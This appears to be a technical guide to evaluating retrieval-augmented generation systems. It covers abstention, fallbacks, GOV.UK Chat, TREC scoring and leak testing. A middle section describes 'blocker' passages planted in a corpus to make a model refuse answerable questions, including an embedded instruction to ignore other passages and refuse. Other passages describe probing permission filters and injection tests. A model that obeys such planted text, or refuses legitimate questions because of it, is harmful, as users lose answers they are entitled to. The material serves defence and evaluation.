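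If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, the one with a rate of 51 per cent gives about 20 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 17 per cent gives about 7. But a low rate alone does not make a model useful. In one round of Artificial Analysis's test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. The firm's overall score therefore subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise refusals, which is equivalent to setting *c* at 1 and *a* at 0. By that measure, abstaining scores higher in the worked example, by 56 points to 38.

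Developers can change this behaviour quickly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 92 per cent for OpenAI's previous model at maximum effort. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores although the models had not become worse.

The models in this test answer from memory, without retrieval. A model that is cautious in this test may not be as cautious when given documents, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's results with and without retrieval show.

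### Alternatives to guessing

When the retrieved context is insufficient, a system can search again instead of declining to answer. This is a sensible start because often the answer is in the corpus and the first search missed it. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a model compares the question with the retrieved passages and identifies what is missing. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the software searches again for "rashes".

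In Google's own test, the system answered 90.1 per cent of 824 questions correctly, even when it had to choose among four document collections. Google gave no figure for questions that the documents cannot answer. For those, repeated searching only adds delay and more chances to find something misleading, so the software needs a limit on the number of searches. If the search for rashes also finds nothing, the assistant should tell the doctor that no reaction is recorded, not that the patient had none.

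More searching does not help when only the user knows the missing fact. An employee who asks "How much parental leave do I get?" without giving a start date could be entitled to 8 or 20 weeks, depending on whether they have worked there for a year. The assistant can ask which applies, or give both figures with their conditions. Giving both is quicker when there are only two cases, but with ten it is better to ask.

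The assistant can also answer from what the model learned in training and say so. This suits stable public facts, such as what an abbreviation in a contract stands for. The company's rule on foster parents is not suitable, because the model could only describe what other employers do. That warning belongs in the sentence it applies to, because the employee can't tell from a general notice at the bottom of the screen which part of the answer came from the policy.

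An assistant that abstains can still be helpful. It can tell the employee that the policy covers birth and adoption but doesn't mention foster parents, and that the personnel office can decide, which is more useful than only saying "I don't know."

Handing the question to a person is the most expensive option. At the rate in the worked example, 3,000 of every 10,000 questions a month would go to staff. The software can reduce their work by passing on the conversation and the passages it found, so that the employee doesn't have to start again. The handed-over questions also show which documents are missing. If twenty people ask about foster parents, the personnel office probably needs to write a rule that covers them.

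### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, uses several of these fallbacks. It became available in the government's mobile app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). It draws on 80,000 pages of guidance, out of 700,000 pages on GOV.UK (Civil Service World, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*).

DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the October 2025 entry in the government's register of such tools, describes how the pilot version worked. A model (Claude Sonnet 4 at the time) first classified the question. If GOV.UK content could answer it, the system retrieved passages and the model wrote an answer, with instructions to ignore its training data. Another model call checked the draft before the user saw it. The system could therefore decline to answer either before it searched or after it had written a draft.

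When the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant pages. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) justifies this on the principle that a partial answer with its limits stated, or no answer, is better than misleading information.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports results from two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app. Accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest test to 90 per cent, and the assistant answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 and 88 per cent figures apply to the same questions, the assistant answered about 79 of every 100 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and left 12 unanswered.

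The assistant may have left the 12 questions unanswered because no guidance exists, the search missed it, or a safety check blocked the answer. Missing guidance calls for a new page and the other two problems call for better software, but the published figures do not break the 12 down by cause. They also do not show how often the assistant answered a question it should have declined.

The team found that the assistant left some questions unanswered in the website pilot because they were too ambiguous, so the developers let it ask for clarification. Other users wanted an adviser who could see their personal records. The assistant cannot yet connect them to one, but the Government Digital Service is working on transfers to departments' support staff.

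The inaccurate answers are often incomplete, which makes them hard for users to recognise. A Public Sector Network commentary discusses a reported case in which the software left out a threshold and did not ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied. Every sentence in such an answer can be true and well cited. A partial answer is safe only if it states what is missing, and the software cannot state a condition it has overlooked. Checking the draft against the conditions in the retrieved guidance would catch some of these omissions, but it would add to an average response time that is already 10.7 seconds. Users in the pilot were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers.

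### When a permission filter hides the answer

Sometimes the corpus contains the answer but a permission filter withholds it. Suppose an employee asks whether the company plans redundancies in the design department, and the only relevant document is a plan restricted to board members. The answer "There are no such plans" would be false, while "You do not have permission to see the plan" would reveal that the plan exists.

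Even a notice that names no document, like Copilot's, reveals that a withheld document exists if it appears only when the filter has removed something. An employee could ask about each department in turn and see which question triggers the notice. Xu and colleagues list several similar attacks for inferring whether a document is in a corpus. In one, the attacker asks questions whose answers depend on the document's presence.

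For secrets of this kind, the reply has to be the same whether or not a hidden document exists. In both cases, the assistant could say, "I found no answer in the documents you can open. Other documents may exist." It must also judge whether the context is sufficient using only the passages the user may read. If the check included the board's plan, the assistant might stop searching early or choose a different fallback, and either could reveal that the plan exists.

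Users can't tell from a uniform reply when it would be worth asking for access. An engineer looking for an ordinary technical manual, for example, would benefit from knowing that it exists in another team's folder. Operators can therefore reserve the uniform reply for documents whose existence is confidential. They can still use that reply to refer users to an office that knows who is entitled to see which documents.

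### Passages planted to provoke a refusal

An attacker can also exploit a system that abstains. Attackers who poison a corpus usually want the model to give a false answer, but a "blocker" passage makes it decline a question it could otherwise answer. A restaurant owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries. Users are unlikely to suspect an attack, because assistants often decline and a refusal contains no claim to check.

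In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) planted one "blocker" passage per question in collections of 2.6 million and 8.8 million documents. Each blocker began with the question itself, which brought it into the top five results, alongside four genuine passages, more than 97 per cent of the time. The rest of its text was designed to make the model reply that it lacked information, or that an answer would be unsafe or misleading.

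They compared three kinds of blocker on six small open models, counting only questions that the model had answered before the attack.

| Text after the question | Questions blocked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to ignore the other passages and refuse | Up to 90% | Fails against models that ignore instructions in documents |
| A fluent text by GPT-4 suggesting that the answer is unavailable | 1–53% | Often too weak to outweigh the genuine passages |
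| A string of words found by trial and error | 28–73% | Looks like nonsense and takes thousands of attempts |

A blocker tuned on one small model seldom worked on another, with success rates of 0 to 19 per cent. Blockers tuned directly against larger models stopped GPT-4o from answering one question out of ten, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash from answering three each, but ten questions are too few to establish a rate. Models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be easier to block, probably because they refuse more readily.

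The researchers tested several defences. A filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, suits the strings found by trial and error, but not the instructions or GPT-4's texts, which read like normal prose. Training a model to ignore embedded instructions helps against the instructions but not the word strings, which contain none. The researchers also tried rewording the question or the documents, which disrupts the match the attacker prepared, and retrieving more passages, so that the blocker is one of more texts the model receives. An operator who expects all three kinds of blocker needs more than one of these defences.

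The trial-and-error method also takes many attempts. It tries 32 variants per round and needed about 160 rounds on average, so one blocker takes about 5,000 edits and as many questions. Limiting how often one account can edit a document, or delaying when edits reach the index, would make the method very slow. Neither measure stops an attacker who can tune the passage on a copy of the same system, or who simply writes an instruction.

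A separate sufficiency check could expose a blocker, although Shafran and colleagues do not list it among their defences. In Joren and colleagues' method, the smaller model splits a long context into pieces and counts the whole as sufficient if any piece is, so a blocker in one piece cannot cancel the answer in another. If the check finds the context sufficient but the model still declines to answer, the software can rerun the query with one passage removed at a time. If removing a passage brings the answer back, the operator knows to inspect that passage.

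Operators can also check the logs for questions that the assistant answered last week but declines today. If the genuine passages haven't changed, operators should look at what else has entered the context since then.

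## Measuring every stage: the TREC retrieval-augmented generation track

An operator can see from a log that an assistant's answers have changed, but has to test the stages separately to find out why. Researchers have been working out how to do this at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Since 2024, TREC has included a track, or shared task, on RAG. All teams search the same corpus and answer the same questions, and NIST's assessors judge a sample of the results.

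| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 113.5 million web passages | The same | 553 million documents |
| Questions | 301 search queries | 105 requests of several sentences | 119 requests, averaging 83 words |
| Longest answer | 400 words | 400 words | 1,024 words |
| Task with supplied passages | Yes | Yes | No |

In the retrieval task, teams return only a ranked list of passages. In the generation task, which the organisers dropped in 2026, every team received the same 100 passages per question and wrote an answer with citations. Differences in the scores therefore came from the writing, not the search. In the third task, teams use their own software to both retrieve passages and write the cited answer.

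One team's results from 2025 illustrate why the separation is useful. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, by Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), lists the University of Tokyo's retrieval run first, with 0.693 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.646 for the organisers' list. But the better ranking hardly improved the team's answers, which covered 49 per cent of the most important facts with its own search and 48 per cent with the supplied passages. Judging by the names of the entries, the same model wrote both sets of answers.

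### Scoring by nuggets and by support

A nugget is a fact for which an assessor can decide whether an answer contains it. Vital nuggets must appear in a good answer, while "okay" nuggets are useful but not essential. The main score is

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully contains}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

For a general question about parental leave, the vital nuggets might be "20 weeks after a year's service" and "8 weeks before that", with "apply online" as an okay nugget. The answer "You get 20 weeks and apply online" would score 50 per cent. The score does not penalise false statements, so an answer with both vital facts and an invented third rule would still score 100 per cent.

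Support scoring covers part of that gap. An assessor compares each sentence with the first passage it cites and decides whether the passage supports all, some or none of it. Partial support counts as half when the organisers calculate citation precision and recall. They judge only the first citation because checking all of them would cost too much, so irrelevant second and third citations don't lower a system's score.

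### Agreement between people and software

Writing the nuggets for one question by hand took NIST's assessors about two and a half hours in 2024, and editing a list that software had drafted took about one. The organisers therefore tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could write the nuggets and mark the answers. To compare its ranking of the systems with the assessors' ranking, they used Kendall's tau:

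$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports a tau of 0.887 when people had edited the nuggets and marked the answers themselves. If there were no ties, about 94 per cent of pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings. When people had written the nuggets from scratch, tau was 0.727, which corresponds to about 86 per cent of pairs.

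On individual questions, average agreement was much lower, between 0.36 and 0.54. Pradeep and colleagues call their method "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". It can help an operator choose between two systems tested on many questions, but it is unreliable for explaining why one employee received a bad answer.

Agreement on individual questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and software only marked the answers. An operator with little staff time should therefore use it to decide what a good answer must contain.

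*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same support grade in 56 per cent of 6,742 cases. Agreement was 72 per cent on another set of questions, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first. Some of that increase may come from assessors adopting the suggested grade.

Another person then re-examined 537 of the disagreements without help from software. This judge agreed with GPT-4o in about half of the cases and with the original assessor in about a third. Assessors had overlooked supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o had missed unsupported details at the end of sentences and confused police with security specialists. One person's second opinion doesn't settle who was right, but the human grades contain errors too, so the 56 per cent figure doesn't measure GPT-4o's accuracy.

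### The dispute over automatic judges

The track also uses UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model grade how relevant a passage is to a question. After the 2024 round, the tool's supporters concluded that such grades could replace human grades when comparing systems. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) gives the main objection, which is that grading passages for relevance is the same job a reranker does. A judge's grades may therefore show that it ranks passages well without being a valid test of a ranking method. A team that used the judging model as its reranker would get excellent scores even where people disagreed with the model.

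Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*. They had two small models grade documents with UMBRELA's instructions and submitted the documents with high grades. The official evaluation also decided relevance by UMBRELA grades, but only 45.5 per cent of the submitted documents counted as relevant, so copying the instructions does not guarantee a good score. Models can apply the same instructions differently. In the team's development data, one of the small models graded 76 per cent of the documents as relevant, while GPT-5.5 graded 49 per cent as relevant.

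Partial human checking can miss an automated judge's mistakes. According to NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track*, assessors in several conditions of the 2024 round never saw passages that UMBRELA had graded as irrelevant, so their judgments cannot reveal relevant passages that the software wrongly rejected.

Defenders of automatic judges can point out that their rankings of systems usually agree well with those of human assessors. In 2025 the track invited teams to submit relevance grades, and the best entries matched the human grade on a five-point scale only 30 to 34 per cent of the time. Yet the organisers' combination of several models ranked the retrieval systems in much the same order as the assessors did. Errors on single passages can cancel out over many questions, but not if the judge consistently favours one kind of system, as critics fear.

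The scores depend heavily on who judges the answers. The table shows the share of vital nuggets that Upadhyay and colleagues report for three teams' answers in 2025. Each team's answers are the same in every row.

| How the organisers scored the answers | RMIT-IR | ncsu-las | WaterlooClarke |
|---|---|---|---|
| People edited the nuggets and marked the answers | 39% | 37% | 32% |
| People edited the nuggets, software marked the answers | 48% | 50% | 42% |
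| Software did both, using passages that people had judged relevant | 49% | 53% | 51% |
| Software did everything | 43% | 41% | 43% |

RMIT-IR ranks first of the three when people mark the answers but last when software writes the nuggets from passages that people chose. Software also marked these answers more generously than people did, whereas in 2024 it had been stricter. Scores from different years therefore cannot be compared with each other, or with a vendor's own test, unless the judge and the nuggets are the same.

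The gap was larger in 2026. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report that the median entry covered 48.8 per cent of the vital nuggets that people wrote for 25 requests, but 15.5 per cent of those that software wrote for the same requests. GPT-6.1 Sol marked the answers against both lists, so the difference comes from the lists themselves. Longer answers tended to cover more of the software's nuggets, which probably include more detail than a person would demand.

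People sometimes prefer an answer with fewer facts. In 2026, assessors compared reports from two of Zendel and colleagues' systems, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the other on the open model GLM-5. In the first batch, they preferred the GLM-5 system on 13 of 17 requests, although it covered fewer facts and cost about a fifth as much to run. On a request about school safety, its report contained a quarter of the vital facts and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the GPT-5.6 system's report contained three quarters and won 6 of 14. In the second batch, assessors wrote nuggets before comparing the reports and preferred the GPT-5.6 system, although not by a statistically significant margin.

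The GLM-5 reports were shorter and easier to read, but neither difference predicted which requests they would win. Coverage should count for more in a pharmacist's assistant, where a missing fact is serious, while the readers' preference may be the better measure for a general introduction to a subject.

When software compares two answers, their order can also affect the result. When Zendel and colleagues had a model choose between two of their own systems, the same system won 38 per cent of the decided comparisons when its answer came first and 77 per cent when it came second. Testing both orders removes much of this bias from the total. In another comparison, changing only the judging model changed a system's win rate from 17.5 to 45 per cent.

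TREC set up a track called Auto-Judge because each of its other tracks had chosen its own judging model with little evidence that it was the best choice. In 2026, teams submitted their judges' predicted scores for comparison with manual assessment. The organisers also want to learn how such judges can be misled, which matters more once developers tune their products to score well with them.

### Finding the stage that failed

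Even a perfect judge of final answers could not identify the stage at fault. Suppose a system has four stages, each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and all four must succeed. If their failures are independent, the share of correct answers is

$$0.9^4 = 0.6561 \approx 66\%$$

Three stages at 99 per cent and one at 68 per cent give the same result. Perfecting the weak stage would then raise the score to 97 per cent, while perfecting any other stage would add less than one point.

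To tell these cases apart, the operator gives one stage a perfect input and runs the rest of the system as usual. Somebody first has to identify the passages that contain the answer to each test question.

| Perfect input | Stages still at work | Correct if every stage is at 90% | Correct if reranking is at 68% and the others at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Indexing, retrieval, reranking, writing | 66% | 66% |
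| An index with accurate, complete passages | Retrieval, reranking, writing | 73% | 67% |
| A candidate list that includes the necessary passages | Reranking, writing | 81% | 67% |
| A context that includes the necessary passages | Writing | 90% | 99% |

The jump from 67 to 99 per cent in the last column identifies the reranker. The same method works on a single wrong answer. If the model answers correctly once the missing passage is in its context, the fault lies in a stage before generation.

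The test of the writing stage should include some of the irrelevant passages that a real search returns. Models do better without them, so removing them all would overstate how well the writing stage performs. The questions should be about private or recently changed facts, so that the operator does not credit the retriever with answers that came from the model's memory.

Irankhah and colleagues' results suggest how much information can be lost after a successful search. Their retrieved documents scored 0.910 for the human-written nuggets they contained, with vital nuggets given twice the weight of okay ones, but the answers covered only 46.1 per cent of the vital nuggets. These figures do not measure the loss exactly, because the answering system used a slightly different selection of documents. In development tests, the team used the official nuggets as a stand-in for perfect evidence selection.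 This raised the share of vital nuggets in the answers from 36.3 to 48.1 per cent, so more than half were still missing.

Zendel and colleagues held the evidence constant and changed the model that wrote the reports, giving an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the passages that a stronger system had collected. Its reports scored 1.27 out of 3, compared with 1.87 to 2.33 for the team's GPT-5.6 systems, and better helper models did not improve them. For this team, a better writing model helped more than further work on search. Ten of twelve changes to the structure of another system moved its score by no more than 0.07, the equivalent of one request in a test of 15.

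Some faults appear only in a record of the system's steps. On a request about legal rules for AI in hiring, the GLM-5 system scored zero and lost all eight comparisons. The record showed that it had searched 12 times and written a 922-word draft. A reviewing step then prompted the model to add a citation to the opening sentence. The model returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted it as the whole report. Checking the length of the revision would have prevented this, while a new retriever or a larger model might not have.

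Agents that search the live web are harder to test because search results change from day to day. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this by using a fixed collection, but its roughly 100,000 documents were all chosen for its own questions, as Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*. They moved the evidence for those questions into the corpus of 553 million documents that TREC used in 2026, which makes the search more realistic.

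### What quality tests miss

A system can do well on every measure described so far and still leak documents that the user is not allowed to see. Ordinary test questions, such as those about parental leave, do not ask for another customer's lease, so an assistant with its permission check switched off would score just as well, or better if the forbidden documents were useful. To find leaks, testers have to send adversarial probes, which are requests that try to make the system do something it must not do.

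A test without any leaks sets a limit on the leak rate but does not prove that it is zero. If each probe has an independent chance *p* of causing a leak, the chance that *n* probes cause none is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Arceo and Narsing's 300 cross-tenant probes produced no leaks, so the upper bound on the leak rate is 1 per cent. For their 90 injection probes, the upper bound is 3.3 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 similar requests would cause about 100 leaks. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would require 3,000 probes without a leak.

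The formula assumes that the probes are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request for one contract will probably all fail or all succeed, so they test little more than a single probe does. Testers should vary the user accounts, documents, file types and languages. Liu and colleagues mention a filter that blocked attempts in English to extract private text but leaked it in 7.5 per cent of Arabic attempts and 17.5 per cent of Swahili ones.

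The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. An adaptive attacker adjusts after each refusal and repeats whatever works, so a very low average rate gives no protection if one reliable method exists. Operators need people who know how the defence works and have time to try to defeat it.

A probe must also be able to succeed when there is no defence. When researchers tried to reconstruct intensive care notes from embeddings, their first attack recovered almost nothing, even from unprotected embeddings. If they had added encryption then, the low recovery rate would have made the encryption look effective. Testers can avoid this mistake by running every attack on an unprotected copy first.

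### Gaps in security research

Published research covers these risks unevenly. Xu and colleagues classified 135 security studies: 64 mainly about attacks, 56 about defences and 15 about evaluation. Only four of the defences act mainly on the corpus, where 42 of the attacks begin. Later filters can still stop some planted documents, but they often look for text that seems abnormal, and newer attacks use fluent passages that fit the corpus.

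Defences and evaluations also rarely address attacks whose targets nobody can list in advance, such as all future questions on a topic or the whole of an unknown corpus. Of the 64 attack studies, 31 are of this kind, compared with 2 of the 56 defence studies and 1 of the 15 evaluations, and those three all concern confidentiality. In this selection, no defence against false answers was designed mainly for questions the attacker does not know beforehand. A vendor's test on a fixed list of questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would resist an attack on a whole topic.

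These counts come from 135 studies. Experts chose 132 of the 552 eligible studies that Xu and colleagues found up to April 2026, then added three more. They assigned each study only to the first stage at which its main method acts. A different selection could change the exact ratios, but is unlikely to eliminate a gap of 31 to 2. Few of the defences had been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

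Researchers also use the word "protection" for different results. In a survey published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues sorted 118 defence papers by what each had measured. One defence may hide a watermark in a database to prove later that somebody used it, while another keeps unauthorised users from retrieving documents. Researchers report both as successful protection, but the watermark does not stop anyone from reading the data.

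Of the 118 papers, 21 (17.8 per cent) mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed. Of the papers about copyright or ownership, 73.3 per cent mainly measured whether an owner could detect the use of a corpus, and none mainly measured whether protected wording appeared in the answers. Two people classified every paper and their agreement was high, so the classification seems reliable.

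The difference matters to a buyer because success on one measure can hide failure on another. The filter stopped the copying of long passages but let an attacker recover nearly half of the hidden facts. A defence can also protect the data by making the system useless. One method that Liu and colleagues describe reduced copying by dropping passages whose embeddings lay outside a set range of distances from the question's, but a score for answer quality fell from 0.39 to 0.13. Buyers should ask what event the vendor counted, how often it happened without the defence, and how many ordinary questions the system still answered correctly.

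### When to test again

A change that improves the average score can still make individual answers worse. If a new retriever fixes ten answers in a test of 100 but spoils seven that were correct, the score still rises by three points. Operators should therefore keep the old results and compare the new ones with them question by question. They should also be cautious about drawing conclusions from small differences. Zendel and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage among their four leading systems on the 17 and 25 requests with official scores in 2026.

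Which tests to repeat depends on what changed. Correcting a salary table does not require repeating the prompt injection tests, but switching to a new language model requires broader testing because it affects writing, citations, refusals and resistance to attack.

| Stage | Question | Test | Measure | Test again after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Can a false document enter the corpus? | Submit harmless planted documents by every route open to outsiders and staff | Share of planted documents admitted; share of genuine ones rejected | A new source or changed upload rights |
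| Permissions | Can users obtain text they may not read? | Ask for invented secrets from several test accounts, then withdraw access and ask again | Leaks per probe, with the upper bound; delay before a withdrawal takes effect | Changed permissions, a new tool or a software update |
| Indexing | Are the passages accurate, complete and current? | Compare passages with their originals; edit and delete test documents | Share of passages with errors; age of the oldest copy | New documents or file types, or new software for reading and splitting them |
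| Retrieval | Does the search find the necessary passages? | Ask questions whose passages are known | Recall@k | Many new documents or a new embedding model |
| Reranking | Do the necessary passages stay on the short list? | Supply candidates that include them | Share of necessary passages kept | A new reranker or a different number of passages |
| Writing | Does the model use the passages correctly? | Supply the necessary passages together with realistic irrelevant ones | Vital nuggets covered; false statements | A new model or changed instructions |
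| Citations | Do the sources support the statements? | Have people check a sample of statements against the cited passages | Citation recall and precision | A new model or a changed citation format |
| Fallback | Does the system decline when it should? | Remove the answer from a test corpus and ask for it, then restore it and ask again | Share of unsupported answers; share of needless refusals | A new model, new documents or a changed threshold |
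| Resistance to attack | Can retrieved text control the answer or send data out? | Let testers who know the defences plant instructions and adapt them | Successful attacks per attempt and per series of attempts | A new model, tool or outgoing channel |
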